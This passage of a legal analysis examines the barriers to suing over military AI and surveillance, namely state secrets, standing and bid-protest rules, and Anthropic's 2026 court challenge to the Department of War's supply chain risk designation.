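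The privilege can cover facts that are already widely known. Abu Zubaydah, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, wanted two former CIA contractors to testify about his treatment at a secret prison in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him there. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), the Supreme Court still let the government refuse to confirm the location, partly because allies need to trust American intelligence agencies to keep secrets. Press reports about military AI may therefore be of limited use in court. The Congressional Research Service notes reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. A plaintiff who sought details of that use could expect the government to claim the privilege.

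### A right to sue

A law can bind the government without letting anybody sue over a violation. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that only Congress can create a private right to enforce a federal statute. The Posse Comitatus Act provides for fines and prison but does not mention civil suits. In September 2025 a federal judge in California nonetheless let the state sue under the courts' general power to stop officials from acting unlawfully, and ruled that the Trump administration had violated the Act by using troops in Los Angeles. The Ninth Circuit put the judge's order on hold two days later.

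FISA lets people sue over illegal surveillance, but the Al-Haramain Islamic Foundation ultimately lost its suit against the government. In 2004 the government accidentally gave the charity's lawyers a classified document showing that it had been listening to them. The courts refused to let them use the document, so they built a case from public evidence and won damages in 2010. The Ninth Circuit reversed the award two years later. It held that Congress had allowed claims against "persons" who broke the law but had not clearly consented to claims against the United States.

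A plaintiff who wants an injunction can usually sue under the APA instead, but the statute excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war". That exception might cover a dispute about a drone squadron in combat, but it is unlikely to cover one about buying location data in Virginia.

### Jewel v. NSA, 2008 to 2022

These barriers do the most damage when they combine. Carolyn Jewel and other AT&T customers sued the National Security Agency on September 18, 2008. They had unusually good evidence from Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, who had described a secret room in San Francisco where, the plaintiffs alleged, the company copied internet traffic for the agency.

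In January 2010 a district judge dismissed the case, ruling that the plaintiffs' grievance was no different from everyone else's. The Ninth Circuit revived it in December 2011. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents that confirmed much about the agency's programs. The next month Judge Jeffrey White ruled that the state secrets privilege did not require him to dismiss the plaintiffs' statutory claims.

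In February 2015 White ruled against the plaintiffs on their Fourth Amendment claim about internet surveillance. He found that the public evidence did not prove the NSA had collected their own messages, and that the government could not fully defend itself without revealing secrets. In April 2019, after examining classified evidence in private, he dismissed their remaining claims on similar grounds. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in August 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case on June 13, 2022.

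The litigation had taken almost 14 years, and no court had decided whether the surveillance was lawful. Meanwhile, Congress had renewed section 702 twice, and the NSA had ended some of the programs in the complaint and changed others.

### A person in the files

Suppose the Department's intelligence unit built its files on thousands of Americans by buying phone location data from a broker and having a model attach names and note who attended protests. A person in those files would probably never find out. If she sued on suspicion alone, a court would dismiss her case for lack of standing under *Clapper*.

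A leak would change that. After Snowden revealed an order for Verizon's call records, the ACLU, a Verizon customer, sued within days. In May 2015, 23 months later, a federal appeals court in New York ruled in *ACLU v. Clapper* that Congress had never authorized the program, under which the NSA collected records of nearly every American phone call. The government had relied on a statute that covered records "relevant" to an investigation, and had secretly interpreted "relevant" to include almost all call records. The court held that the collection itself was enough of an injury for the ACLU to sue, even if no analyst had looked at the records of its calls.

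Our plaintiff would need a similar document showing that the broker's data included her phone. The Department might answer with *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that thousands of people with false terrorist alerts in their credit files had no standing to seek damages, because the company had not sent those files to anyone. An AI-generated profile that nobody has opened looks somewhat similar. She could reply that a government search is an injury in itself. Hers would be the stronger argument if the Fourth Amendment covers purchased data, but whether it does is also the main question in her case.

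The political question doctrine should not trouble her much, since courts routinely decide whether the government has searched Americans illegally. The state secrets privilege would be a greater obstacle, because the Department could admit that it bought the data and still refuse to disclose what the model did with it. The Stored Communications Act does not cover the broker's sale, so her right to sue would have to come from the Fourth Amendment and perhaps the Privacy Act of 1974. That act restricts government records of how Americans exercise their First Amendment rights and lets individuals sue, but it has an exception for authorized law enforcement.

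She would have an easier route to a judge if the government prosecuted her. Prosecutors who use evidence from FISA surveillance must notify the defendant, who can then ask the court to exclude it. The majority in *Clapper* cited this as proof that section 702 surveillance could be reviewed in court. But prosecutors had not been giving the notices, and the first came in October 2013, eight months after the ruling. The ACLU and CDT accuse the government of still withholding notice, and of sometimes using "parallel construction", in which agents recreate the evidence by another route to hide how they first got it. The notice rule would also be little help to her if the Department is right that FISA doesn't cover buying data.

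Defendants who are notified of surveillance can get a court to rule on whether it was legal, though seldom quickly. The FBI arrested Agron Hasbajrami, a Brooklyn man, on terrorism charges in 2011. He learned of section 702's role in his case only in 2014, after he had pleaded guilty. In December 2024 a federal judge held that the FBI had violated the Fourth Amendment by searching section 702 data for his messages without a warrant, but she allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith.

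Companies that receive surveillance orders can also challenge them, and they know about the orders from the first day. McDaniel reports that some lawmakers feared such challenges if section 702 lapsed. A data broker that sells its data willingly has no reason to bring a challenge.

### A service member with an order

Captain Nathan Smith was an Army intelligence officer in Kuwait, working on the campaign against the Islamic State. He supported the campaign but thought it illegal, because the War Powers Resolution of 1973 generally limits a president to 60 days of fighting without authorization from Congress. On May 4, 2016, he sued President Obama, seeking a declaration on whether the campaign was legal and arguing that his orders conflicted with his oath to the Constitution.

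Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly dismissed *Smith v. Obama* on November 21, 2016. She held that the conflict with his oath did not give Smith standing, and that whether Congress had authorized the campaign against the Islamic State was a political question. Smith appealed, and in July 2018, while the campaign was still going on, the D.C. Circuit found the case moot because he was no longer serving in the operation and a ruling could no longer help him. It also vacated the lower court's decision.

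Suppose a sergeant in 2028 is ordered to launch drones that will choose human targets by themselves. She might serve in the Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants the command to begin operating by October 1, 2027. If she faces prosecution for refusing, her injury is more concrete than Smith's, but Smith could cite a statute with a numerical limit. The sergeant could cite Directive 3000.09, and the Department could reply that the weapon had passed its review or that the deputy secretary had waived the review. If she is already in a combat zone, the APA may not apply. A nine-month deployment would end before most courts of appeals had heard her case.

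She could refuse the order and raise its illegality as a defense at her court-martial. Michael New, an Army medic, tried this in 1995, when he refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission in Macedonia. The military judge treated the legality of the mission as a political question and ruled the order lawful. The Army convicted New and gave him a bad-conduct discharge, which the highest military court upheld in 2001. Military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is plainly illegal, as an order to shoot prisoners would be.

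The sergeant's best argument would be that these drones cannot tell civilians from fighters, so launching them would be a war crime. She would need test results to prove it, and the Department has probably classified them. Her refusal would not stop the attack, since her commander could give the order to someone else.

### Are the barriers justified?

The first argument for the barriers is the separation of powers. Federal judges decide disputes between parties with something at stake, and in *Laird* the Supreme Court warned against turning them into "continuing monitors of the wisdom and soundness of Executive action". The second is secrecy. The majority in *Clapper* pointed out that if a court had to tell each plaintiff whether the government was watching, a terrorist could find out by filing a lawsuit. The third is democratic control, since voters can remove a president who fights a war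 badly but cannot remove a judge. Any elected government would also find it hard to direct an army if each captain could challenge the war in court before obeying.

Critics reply that this leaves some laws with no one to enforce them. The *Clapper* majority held that even if nobody else could sue, that would not be a reason to find standing. The ACLU and CDT describe the result as "a legal vacuum of sorts", in which government lawyers decide in secret what is lawful and then block review. They cite the NSA's warrantless wiretapping after September 11, which the Justice Department approved in secret memoranda that the public saw only years later. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote the *Jaber* opinion, which held that the court could not review the drone strike. In a separate opinion, she doubted that anyone else would review it and called congressional oversight "a joke".

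The defense is most convincing for decisions in battle, where judges lack the information and the time, and where Congress can cut off the money. It is much weaker for surveillance of Americans. Congress passed FISA to restrain this kind of spying and gave its victims a right to sue, so a court that turns them away is hardly deferring to Congress. Voters also can't do much about a program they have never heard of. The worry about tipping off terrorists is real, but it doesn't explain why a court couldn't rule on a whole program without saying whose messages were in it. The judges in *ACLU v. Clapper* did that after a leak made it possible for someone to sue.

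## Bid protests over military AI contracts

A company that wants to sell AI to the Department of War can complain much earlier than a person whose information is in the Department's files, because it sees the terms before anyone signs them and doesn't need a leak to prove what they are. If it files a bid protest in time with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency normally has to put the purchase on hold without the company having to persuade a judge first. But a protest only covers whether the agency made the purchase properly, and the Department buys much of its AI in ways that are hard to protest.

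### How GAO handles a protest

GAO's main protest powers come from the Competition in Contracting Act of 1984, under which only an "interested party" can file a protest. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2025) quotes the Act's definition of that term as "an actual or prospective bidder or offeror whose direct economic interest" the award would affect. In practice that means a company that has bid or is about to, so a civil liberties group does not qualify.

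Bid protest deadlines are short. A company that objects to the terms of a solicitation (the document in which an agency invites bids) must protest before bids are due. It must file most other protests within 10 days of when it learned, or should have learned, of the problem. A losing bidder is often entitled to a debriefing, in which the agency explains its choice, and the 10 days then run from the debriefing.

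GAO notifies the agency within a day, and that notice triggers the automatic stay. If the agency has not yet awarded the contract, it cannot do so during the stay. If it has, it must tell the winner to stop work, provided the notice arrives within 10 days of the award or five days of the debriefing, whichever is later. The agency has 30 days to produce its documents and defend itself. GAO must rule within 100 days of the filing.

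An agency can override the stay. Before an award, a senior procurement official must find in writing that "urgent and compelling circumstances" do not permit waiting. After an award, the official need only find that going ahead is in the best interests of the United States. The protester can ask the Claims Court to undo the override, though a judge would probably hesitate if the Department said that troops in combat needed the system.

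GAO reviews whether the agency acted reasonably and followed the law and its own solicitation. It does not pick the best bid. GAO (2025) told Congress that it received 1,688 cases in fiscal 2025, 6 percent fewer than the year before. It decided 380 protests on the merits and sustained 53 of them, or 14 percent. The law firm Covington (2025) thinks filings fell because an overhaul of federal procurement early that year greatly reduced the number of contracts. Protests at the Claims Court rose, according to SmallGovCon's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Report*.

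The 14 percent figure leaves out cases in which the agency fixed the problem before a ruling. When those are included, protesters obtained some relief 52 percent of the time. For example, an agency can change a contract clause that it doesn't want to defend.

The Air Force was the only agency that refused to follow GAO's recommendations fully in fiscal 2025. It had asked for portable satellite terminals that were already certified for a military network. ATP Gov offered certified terminals for about $300 million, but iGov Technologies won with a bid of about $180 million for terminals that still needed recertification. GAO sustained ATP's protest in December 2024. But ATP had missed the five-day deadline after its debriefing, so work was not stayed and iGov had already been working for months.

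The Air Force told GAO that starting again would cause costs and delays with "unacceptable impacts on national security". GAO replied that the Air Force had made those costs and delays worse by letting the work continue and waiting more than a month to raise the issue. ATP's only remedy was reimbursement of its legal fees. A developer that files a few days late could likewise win its protest and still see a competitor's model go into service.

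In November 2026, GAO reported that no agency had refused any of its recommendations in fiscal 2026. A government shutdown closed GAO's protest office from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and extended deadlines in the 249 pending cases by up to 43 days.

### The Claims Court

For much of American history, losing bidders could not sue. The Federal Circuit's *percipient.ai, Inc. v. United States* (2025) traces the change to 1956, when the Claims Court's predecessor heard a complaint from Heyer Products, which alleged that the government had passed over its lower bid in retaliation. Federal district courts began hearing bid protests in 1970, but Congress ended that in 2001, leaving the Claims Court as the only trial court for them.

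Crouch (2025), in *Non-IP En Banc*, explains that the current statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1491(b)(1), lets a company challenge three things: a solicitation, an award or proposed award, or any alleged violation of law "in connection with a procurement or a proposed procurement". The Claims Court has no 100-day limit and no automatic stay, so a protester that needs a pause must ask for a preliminary injunction. A company that loses at GAO can try again in the Claims Court.

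Under the APA's standard, the judge in a protest overturns the agency's decision only if it lacked a rational basis or broke a procurement law. The error must also have hurt the protester's chances of winning the contract. Section 1491(b)(3) also requires courts to give "due regard to the interests of national defense and national security" and to resolve protests quickly.

A court can give due regard to national defense and still rule against the military. In 2016 the Army planned to hire a contractor to develop a new version of its battlefield intelligence system. Palantir, which already sold similar software, argued that the Army had ignored a statute that favors commercial products. GAO rejected the protest, but that October a Claims Court judge blocked the purchase until the Army had properly considered buying a commercial product. Palantir had identified a specific legal duty that the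 Army had not carried out. It won the work in 2019.

### Challenging an "any lawful use" clause

Suppose the Department invites bids for a model to summarize intelligence reports, and the solicitation contains an "any lawful use" clause. A developer wants the contract but will not drop its ban on mass domestic surveillance.

A developer that wants to challenge a clause in a military AI solicitation has to object before bids are due. The rule comes from *Blue & Gold Fleet v. United States* (2007). After the National Park Service chose another company to run the ferries to Alcatraz, the previous operator, Blue & Gold Fleet, complained that the solicitation should have required bidders to pay certain wages. The Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, held that a bidder who could have seen an error in a solicitation and did not object before the deadline had waived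 the objection. The rule stops companies from saving a complaint in case they lose. It also means that a developer cannot submit a bid, hope to negotiate the clause away, and protest if that fails.

The developer should have little trouble establishing standing, because it is a prospective bidder and the clause keeps it out of a competition it could otherwise enter. If it protests promptly, it does not have to submit a bid on terms it rejects.

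On the merits, the developer would argue that the clause is unduly restrictive. Procurement law lets agencies include restrictive terms only to the extent they need them, and GAO reviews whether the agency's explanation withstands logical scrutiny. The developer could point out that the Department used Claude for more than a year with the same two restrictions, and that a program for summarizing reports has no obvious need to choose targets.

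A developer could also argue that AI companies customarily attach usage policies to their models. In *CGI Federal v. United States* (2015), the Federal Circuit sided with a company that objected to new payment terms in Medicare contracts. The terms departed from customary commercial practice, and the rules for commercial purchases did not allow that without a waiver. The administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation since 2025, so the developer would have to check how much of that protection is left. Even under the older rules, an agency could refuse a standard software license that did not meet its needs.

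Both arguments depend on what the Department needs, and the Department has a large advantage on that question. When a requirement concerns national defense, GAO lets an agency aim for "the highest possible reliability" instead of merely reasonable results. A company's reluctance to meet a requirement does not make the requirement unreasonable. The Department would say that an analyst cannot stop to ask a lawyer whether a query breaks a vendor's policy, and that it wants the same terms for every model on its networks. It could add that it still has competition because other developers accept the clause.

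Before the Defense Department awarded JEDI, a contract worth up to $10 billion over 10 years to put much of the military's data on one company's cloud, Oracle protested the plan to choose a single winner, among other things. GAO denied the protest in November 2018. In July 2019, the Claims Court found that the Department had not properly justified choosing a single winner, but Oracle still lost because it did not meet a separate minimum requirement for data centers. The Federal Circuit upheld that result in 2020 and accepted that the requirement served the Department's security needs. An AI developer could likewise show that part of a solicitation was unlawful and still lose because it did not meet another requirement.

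*MVL USA v. United States* is a more encouraging case for the developer, though it did not concern the military's needs in battle. President Biden had ordered agencies to require labor agreements with unions on most federal construction projects of $35 million or more. Several builders protested, and a Claims Court judge ruled for them in January 2025. The agencies had applied the order uniformly, although their own market research suggested that the agreements would reduce competition on the projects at issue.

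Hegseth's January 2026 order has the same weakness, since it put one "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract, whatever the contract was for. A developer protesting a purchase of software for drafting maintenance manuals could ask why the Department needed the right to use it for surveillance. The Department might answer, correctly, that soldiers use general-purpose models for many tasks. The developer would probably lose a protest over an intelligence system but would have a fair chance with a narrow office tool, where its restrictions matter least.

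Even if the developer won, the Department could write a better justification and issue the same clause again. It could also make the clause optional and give higher scores to bidders who accept it. The protest might gain the developer 100 days and a chance to compete, but the Department would not have to buy the developer's model or honor its restrictions.

### Competitors as enforcers

A bid protest may be more useful for enforcing a limit already in a statute or a solicitation, such as the ban on DeepSeek's AI. If a winning bidder built its product on a DeepSeek model, a losing bidder could protest that the award was illegal. The losing bidder would have a direct financial injury, so it would avoid the standing problems that defeated the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. In ATP's protest, one company similarly proved that another's product did not meet a mandatory requirement.

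If Congress passed the Senate committee's rule requiring human supervision of autonomous weapons, a drone maker could make the same argument against a competitor whose drone had no means of supervision. The protest would come before the weapon reached a unit, and GAO can review classified documents that are closed to the public.

Companies protest to win contracts, so if every bidder ignored a limit on military AI, none would have a reason to complain. Protests also cover what the agency is buying, and GAO treats what happens after the award as contract administration, which it does not review. For example, a drone could have every required control on the day of the award and fly without them a year later.

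### Purchases that are hard to protest

The best opportunities to protest come when the Department holds a competition for a new contract, but it has several other ways to buy AI.

| How the Department gets the model | Can the developer protest? |
|---|---|
| A new contract, after a competition | Yes, at GAO or the Claims Court |
| A change to a contract the developer already holds | Usually not, though it can refuse to sign |
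| An order under an existing contract | Usually only at GAO, and only above $35 million |
| Through another contractor | Usually not |
| An "other transaction" agreement | GAO checks only whether the Department could use one; judges disagree about the courts |
| A purchase that excludes the developer under section 3252 | Disputed |
| A purchase that excludes the developer under section 4713 | No, but it can petition the D.C. Circuit |

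Congress raised the threshold for orders from $25 million to $35 million in the defense act for fiscal 2025. In 2025, GAO also began asking protesters more firmly for credible allegations backed by evidence. The fiscal 2026 act lets the Department withhold up to 5 percent of certain payments to an incumbent contractor that files a baseless protest and keeps working while it is pending. This addresses a real abuse, because an incumbent can earn money from the delay it causes. It should not affect a developer that does not already hold the contract.

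#### Suppliers to a contractor

Percipient.ai, which sells image-analysis software, tried to protest as a supplier. In 2020 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the part of the Department that analyzes satellite pictures, asked for bids on a system to store visual intelligence and interpret it with AI. Percipient could do the interpretation but not the storage, so it did not bid. CACI won the contract in January 2021. Lyskawa (2025), in *Fed. Circ. Says AI Co. Not 'Interested Party' In Bid Protest*, puts the value of the procurement at $376.4 million.

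Percipient then offered its software to CACI as a component. CACI tested it and, according to the Department of Justice, found it inferior to what the agency already had. Percipient said the agency had deliberately avoided testing it properly. In January 2023 it sued in the Claims Court under the statute that had helped Palantir. Washington Technology's *Supreme Court lets stand ruling that blocks subcontractors from protesting* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to repeat Palantir's strategy, but Palantir, unlike Percipient, had wanted to bid.

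The Claims Court first let Percipient's case proceed, then dismissed it in May 2023 because it concerned an order under an existing contract. A Federal Circuit panel revived it in 2024. The full court vacated that decision and, on August 28, 2025, ruled against Percipient by seven votes to four. The majority reasoned that "interested party" already had a settled meaning in procurement law when Congress used it in section 1491(b)(1), and that one phrase could not mean different things in the same sentence. The dissenters would have let any company sue if the alleged violation affected its direct economic interest.

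Percipient warned the Supreme Court that the ruling would leave nobody to enforce the preference for commercial products, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The warning has some merit, since CACI had little reason to seek enforcement of a rule that might have taken work away from it. But a big defense system can have hundreds of possible suppliers, and the government would have trouble finishing one if each supplier could sue in the middle of the contract. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on January 12, 2026. CACI's order was due to expire 18 days later, so Percipient would have gained little from a win by then.

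The ruling matters for AI developers because many of them supply the military through another company's platform. If the Department told Palantir to replace Claude in Maven with a model that had no usage restrictions, Anthropic would lose a customer but would not be an actual or prospective bidder.

#### Other transactions

GAO mostly does not review "other transaction" agreements, a flexible type of deal that includes Anthropic's of July 2025, because it does not count them as procurement contracts. It will consider a timely complaint that an agency had no right to use one. In 2018 it sustained Oracle's protest against a cloud agreement with REAN Cloud, originally worth up to $950 million, because the Army had moved from a prototype to full production without meeting the conditions in the statute. But if the Department meets those conditions, GAO will not examine whether an "any lawful use"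 clause in the agreement is reasonable.

Courts have disagreed about which court should hear these disputes. When SpaceX challenged Air Force agreements with three other rocket makers, the Claims Court held in 2019 that it had no jurisdiction because the agreements were not procurements. It transferred the case to a district court in California, which ruled for the government a year later. In January 2020, a district court in Arizona declined to hear MD Helicopters' challenge over an Army prototype, holding that the dispute did concern a procurement and belonged in the Claims Court. Several Claims Court judges have since agreed to hear such cases when the agreement is a step toward a purchase.

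A military AI prototype often is such a step, so a developer would have a decent argument that the Claims Court has jurisdiction. But the developer could spend months litigating that question while the prototype went into use. In March 2025 Hegseth told the Department to use these agreements by default when buying software, together with a streamlined method of inviting commercial proposals. He wanted speed, which the military does need in software, but the order also moved many AI purchases away from the forum where a protest triggers an automatic stay.

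#### Suppliers the Department has excluded

A supply chain risk designation can also block bid protests. Section 3252 lets the secretary limit disclosure of the reasons for excluding a supplier. Once the secretary does that, nobody can contest actions taken under that authority in a bid protest before GAO or in any federal court.

*Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System* (Endrias and Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out two readings of "such authority." The phrase might mean the whole power to exclude a supplier, in which case the secretary can escape review by keeping the reasons secret. Or it could mean only the power to limit disclosure, in which case the supplier can contest the exclusion but not the secrecy. The narrower reading fits the word order, but the broader one makes better sense of the reference to bid protests, since companies protest because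 they lost a contract and rarely because an agency withheld its reasons.

The second half of the sentence is also ambiguous. If "in a bid protest" applies to both GAO and the courts, a supplier could still bring an ordinary APA suit like the one Anthropic filed in California. If it applies only to GAO, the bar covers every federal lawsuit.

Endrias and Rozenshtein thought Anthropic could get around even the broadest version of the bar on judicial review. They argued that the bar does not protect actions that go beyond the statute, and that courts rarely read such a bar to cover constitutional claims unless Congress clearly says so. Hegseth had also published his reasons on social media, which made it hard to argue that national security required hiding them. A secretary who kept his reasons private would have a better chance of invoking the bar. When they wrote, in March 2026, no court had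 interpreted section 3252 or section 4713, and the only publicly reported use of either was a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity company.

Section 4713 is clearer: a supplier cannot protest an exclusion under it, whether or not the secretary keeps the reasons secret.

A designation can also limit a company's ability to protest other matters. GAO normally refuses to hear a protest from a company that could not receive the contract even if the protest succeeded. As long as the section 4713 designation stands, Anthropic would therefore have trouble protesting an "any lawful use" clause in a Department solicitation that the designation covers. Another developer with similar restrictions would have to bring that protest. Anthropic is in a better position with civilian agencies. The General Services Administration restored Anthropic's models to the government's main purchasing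 schedule in April, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

### What Amazon's JEDI injunction achieved

While Oracle was still appealing, the Department awarded JEDI to Microsoft on October 25, 2019. Amazon, which had been the favorite, went straight to the Claims Court on November 22. It alleged that the Department had made mistakes in scoring the bids and that President Trump had pressed officials to keep the contract from Amazon because he disliked its founder, Jeff Bezos, who owns the *Washington Post*.

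Amazon had no automatic stay because it had not filed its protest with GAO. The Department planned to start substantial work in February 2020, and on February 13, 83 days after the complaint, Judge Patricia Campbell-Smith issued a preliminary injunction despite the Department's argument that a delay would harm national security. She thought Amazon would probably succeed on the technical point that one part of Microsoft's price proposal relied on a type of storage that did not meet the requirements. Amazon had to put up $42 million in case the injunction turned out to be wrong.

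The Department asked for time to correct the mistake, and the court granted the request that April. In September the Department chose Microsoft again. The injunction stayed in place, and Amazon continued with its claims about Trump. In January 2021 the Department told Congress that if the judge let those claims go forward, the case might last so long that the Department would have to reconsider JEDI altogether. On April 28 the judge refused to dismiss the claims. On July 6 the Department canceled the contract, saying that its needs had changed.

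The injunction kept Microsoft from moving the military's data onto its cloud for almost 17 months. This greatly benefited Amazon because it left open the question of who should have the contract. In December 2022 the Defense Department replaced JEDI with contracts worth up to $9 billion in total, shared among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, even though Oracle had lost every round of its own protest.

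The injunction left open whether Trump had interfered, and the cancellation ended the case before any judge decided. The Department's inspector general also investigated, but could not reach a firm conclusion because the White House limited what officials could say about their communications with it. The military had called its need for the cloud urgent, but the dispute and cancellation left it waiting three years.

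An AI developer would probably have less leverage from freezing a contract until the delay harms the Department more each month and it prefers to compromise. JEDI was unusually vulnerable to this because it relied on one contract with one winner. By July 2025 the Department had agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. If a protest froze one purchase, officers could keep using another company's model under an agreement that nobody had protested.

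## Court orders before the final ruling

In March 2026 Anthropic needed an early order like the one that had helped Amazon, because customers were already leaving and a final ruling was months away. It asked two courts for such an order, and one granted it and the other denied it, 13 days apart.

### Kinds of interim order

A temporary restraining order is the fastest type of court order available before the final ruling. A federal judge can grant one within hours and, in an emergency, before the other side has responded. It normally lasts no more than 14 days, with one extension of the same length, and is meant to keep things as they are until the judge can hold a full hearing. A judge can grant a preliminary injunction after both sides have submitted evidence, and it can last until the end of the case. Anyone who disobeys either order risks punishment for contempt.

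A stay pending review suspends the government's decision itself, so officials lose their authority to act on it. Section 705 of the APA gives district courts a similar power by letting them postpone when an agency's action takes effect. Judge Rita Lin, who heard Anthropic's case in California, granted both an injunction and a section 705 stay.

Anthropic had asked the judge for a temporary restraining order. The next afternoon she held a 21-minute video conference and scheduled a preliminary injunction hearing instead, according to the docket of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The government had until March 17 to respond. Anthropic had to wait about two weeks longer, but it could win an order that would not expire before the case ended.

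### The four factors

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008) sets the test for a preliminary injunction. The plaintiff must show that:

1. it is likely to win the case;
2. it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction;
3. the balance of hardships between the two sides favors it; and
4. an injunction is in the public interest.

The test for a stay is almost the same. Jean Marc Nken wanted to remain in the United States while a court of appeals reviewed his deportation order. The government argued that he had to meet a much stricter standard, which Congress had written for injunctions against deportation. In *Nken v. Holder*, Chief Justice Roberts (2009) rejected that argument because a stay is not an injunction. He told lower courts to ask whether the applicant has made a strong showing of likely success, whether the applicant will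 suffer irreparable harm without a stay, whether a stay will substantially injure others, and where the public interest lies. The Immigration Policy Center's *Supreme Court Holds Traditional Stay Standard Applies* explains that the first two questions matter most.

Harm is irreparable if a court could not make up for it later. Lost revenue usually doesn't count, because a court can order a losing defendant to pay for it. But a company that sues the federal government under the Administrative Procedure Act cannot collect damages, so even ordinary business losses may be irreparable. Both courts accepted this reasoning in Anthropic's cases.

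Judges often have to rely on the government to tell them which harms can be undone. The Supreme Court thought that deportation by itself was not irreparable, partly because the government's lawyers had assured it that people who later won their cases could return. In 2012 the Justice Department admitted that this assurance was inaccurate. A plaintiff in a military case would be even less able to check such a claim.

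In a lawsuit between two companies, a judge weighs harm to the defendant and the public interest as separate factors. The two merge when the defendant is the government, since the government is supposed to represent the public. A judge then treats the Department's account of what the military needs as evidence of what the public needs. But the public also has an interest in officials obeying the law, so the merged factor can favor either side. It favored Anthropic in California and the Department in the D.C. Circuit.

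### Sonar training in *Winter*

The Navy had planned 14 large training exercises off southern California, ending in January 2009, in which ships would practice finding submarines with a type of sonar that sends out pulses of sound and picks up the echoes. *Supreme Court Says Navy May Continue Sonar Training* (Bowling, 2009) lists the injuries that environmentalists attribute to this sonar, including hearing loss, decompression sickness and strandings. The Navy told the Supreme Court that it had trained there for 40 years without one documented injury to a marine mammal.

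The Natural Resources Defense Council and others sued because the Navy had not prepared a full environmental impact statement. A district judge first banned the sonar from the exercises. The Ninth Circuit thought this went too far, so the judge imposed restrictions instead. The Navy challenged only two of them (McCarty, 2010, *Winter v. NRDC*). One required it to shut off the sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and the other to reduce the sonar's power in water conditions that carry sound unusually far.

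The Supreme Court threw out both restrictions in November 2008. Roberts, writing for five justices, held that the lower courts were wrong to accept a mere possibility of irreparable harm. But he said the result would be the same even if harm to the whales were certain. Senior officers had sworn that crews needed realistic practice against quiet submarines and that the restrictions would interfere with it. Roberts wrote that courts owe "great deference to the professional judgment of military authorities" on such questions, and he did not think the balance between the training and the whales was close. The majority did not decide whether the Navy had broken the law.

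Justice Ginsburg pointed out in dissent that the Navy planned to publish its impact statement after the 14 exercises were over. The law requires the statement first so that an agency can still change its plans. A similar problem could arise with military AI if a statute required testing before deployment and the Department deployed first. A judge who thought the system militarily important could refuse to halt the deployment, and the tests would come too late to affect the decision to deploy.

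However, the restrictions that the Navy had not challenged in *Winter* stayed in place, including a ban on using the sonar within 12 nautical miles of the coast. Roberts wrote that military interests do not always prevail. A plaintiff who asked a judge to switch off a targeting model would probably lose for the same reasons the environmentalists did, but one who asked for a safeguard that officers could work with might not.

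### The California injunction

Anthropic filed sworn statements from five senior employees with its motion. The government's response included Emil Michael's risk memorandum, which Anthropic had not seen before. Lin heard arguments on March 24 and granted the motion two days later (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

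#### Likely success

Lin relied mainly on Anthropic's claim of First Amendment retaliation. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to show that it would have done the same anyway.

Government lawyers argued that the government would not have acted against Anthropic if the company had accepted the Department's terms. Lin replied that the right comparison was what the government would have done if Anthropic had refused the terms and kept quiet. The Department had worked under the same restrictions since March 2025 without treating the company as a threat, and a customer unhappy with a contract would normally just stop buying. Her argument is strongest on the breadth of the ban, which covered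 agencies with nothing to do with war. It is weaker on timing, since Hegseth had threatened the designation two days before Amodei publicly refused his terms.

She also found that the government had probably denied Anthropic due process, since it gave the company no chance to answer the evidence. The Department could not easily claim urgency, because it planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. On the APA claims, she found that the designation probably fell outside section 3252 and that the Department had probably skipped steps the law required. Hegseth's letters to Congress, for example, did not discuss any less intrusive measures. Department regulations also called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who had led many of the contract negotiations, wrote it instead.

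At the hearing, the government's lawyer agreed that Hegseth's ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When Lin asked why Hegseth had published it, the lawyer answered, "I don't know." Yet the government would not agree to an order blocking the ban, because the Department was "continuing to assess the situation". Lin took this as a sign that Anthropic still had something to fear.

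#### Harm and the public interest

Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a violation of constitutional rights is irreparable harm in itself. Anthropic also had evidence of commercial harm. More than 100 corporate customers had contacted it with concerns about the government's actions, and three deals close to signing, worth over $180 million in total, had collapsed. Its chief financial officer estimated that the company could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, depending on how broadly customers read the ban.

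The government suggested that Anthropic could recover its losses in the Claims Court. Lin disagreed because the company was challenging policies that excluded it from government work, not trying to enforce a contract.

On the merged factor, the government mainly argued that a hostile company might sabotage a model used in national security systems. Lin answered that the Department could avoid that risk by not using Claude, which her injunction allowed. The government also wanted Anthropic to post a bond to cover any spending on unwanted technology. Lin set the bond at $100 because the injunction did not require the government to buy anything.

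### The D.C. Circuit's refusal

Anthropic filed its emergency motion in the D.C. Circuit late on March 11. The government responded on March 19, Anthropic replied on March 23, and Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao denied the motion on April 8. The motion took 28 days to resolve, while Lin took 17 days to hold a hearing and write a 43-page opinion.

The panel did not say who was likely to win. It wrote that the case raised "novel and difficult questions" and that earlier decisions offered little help. The questions included what counts as a supply chain risk and whether the Department had yet taken the kind of action the court could review.

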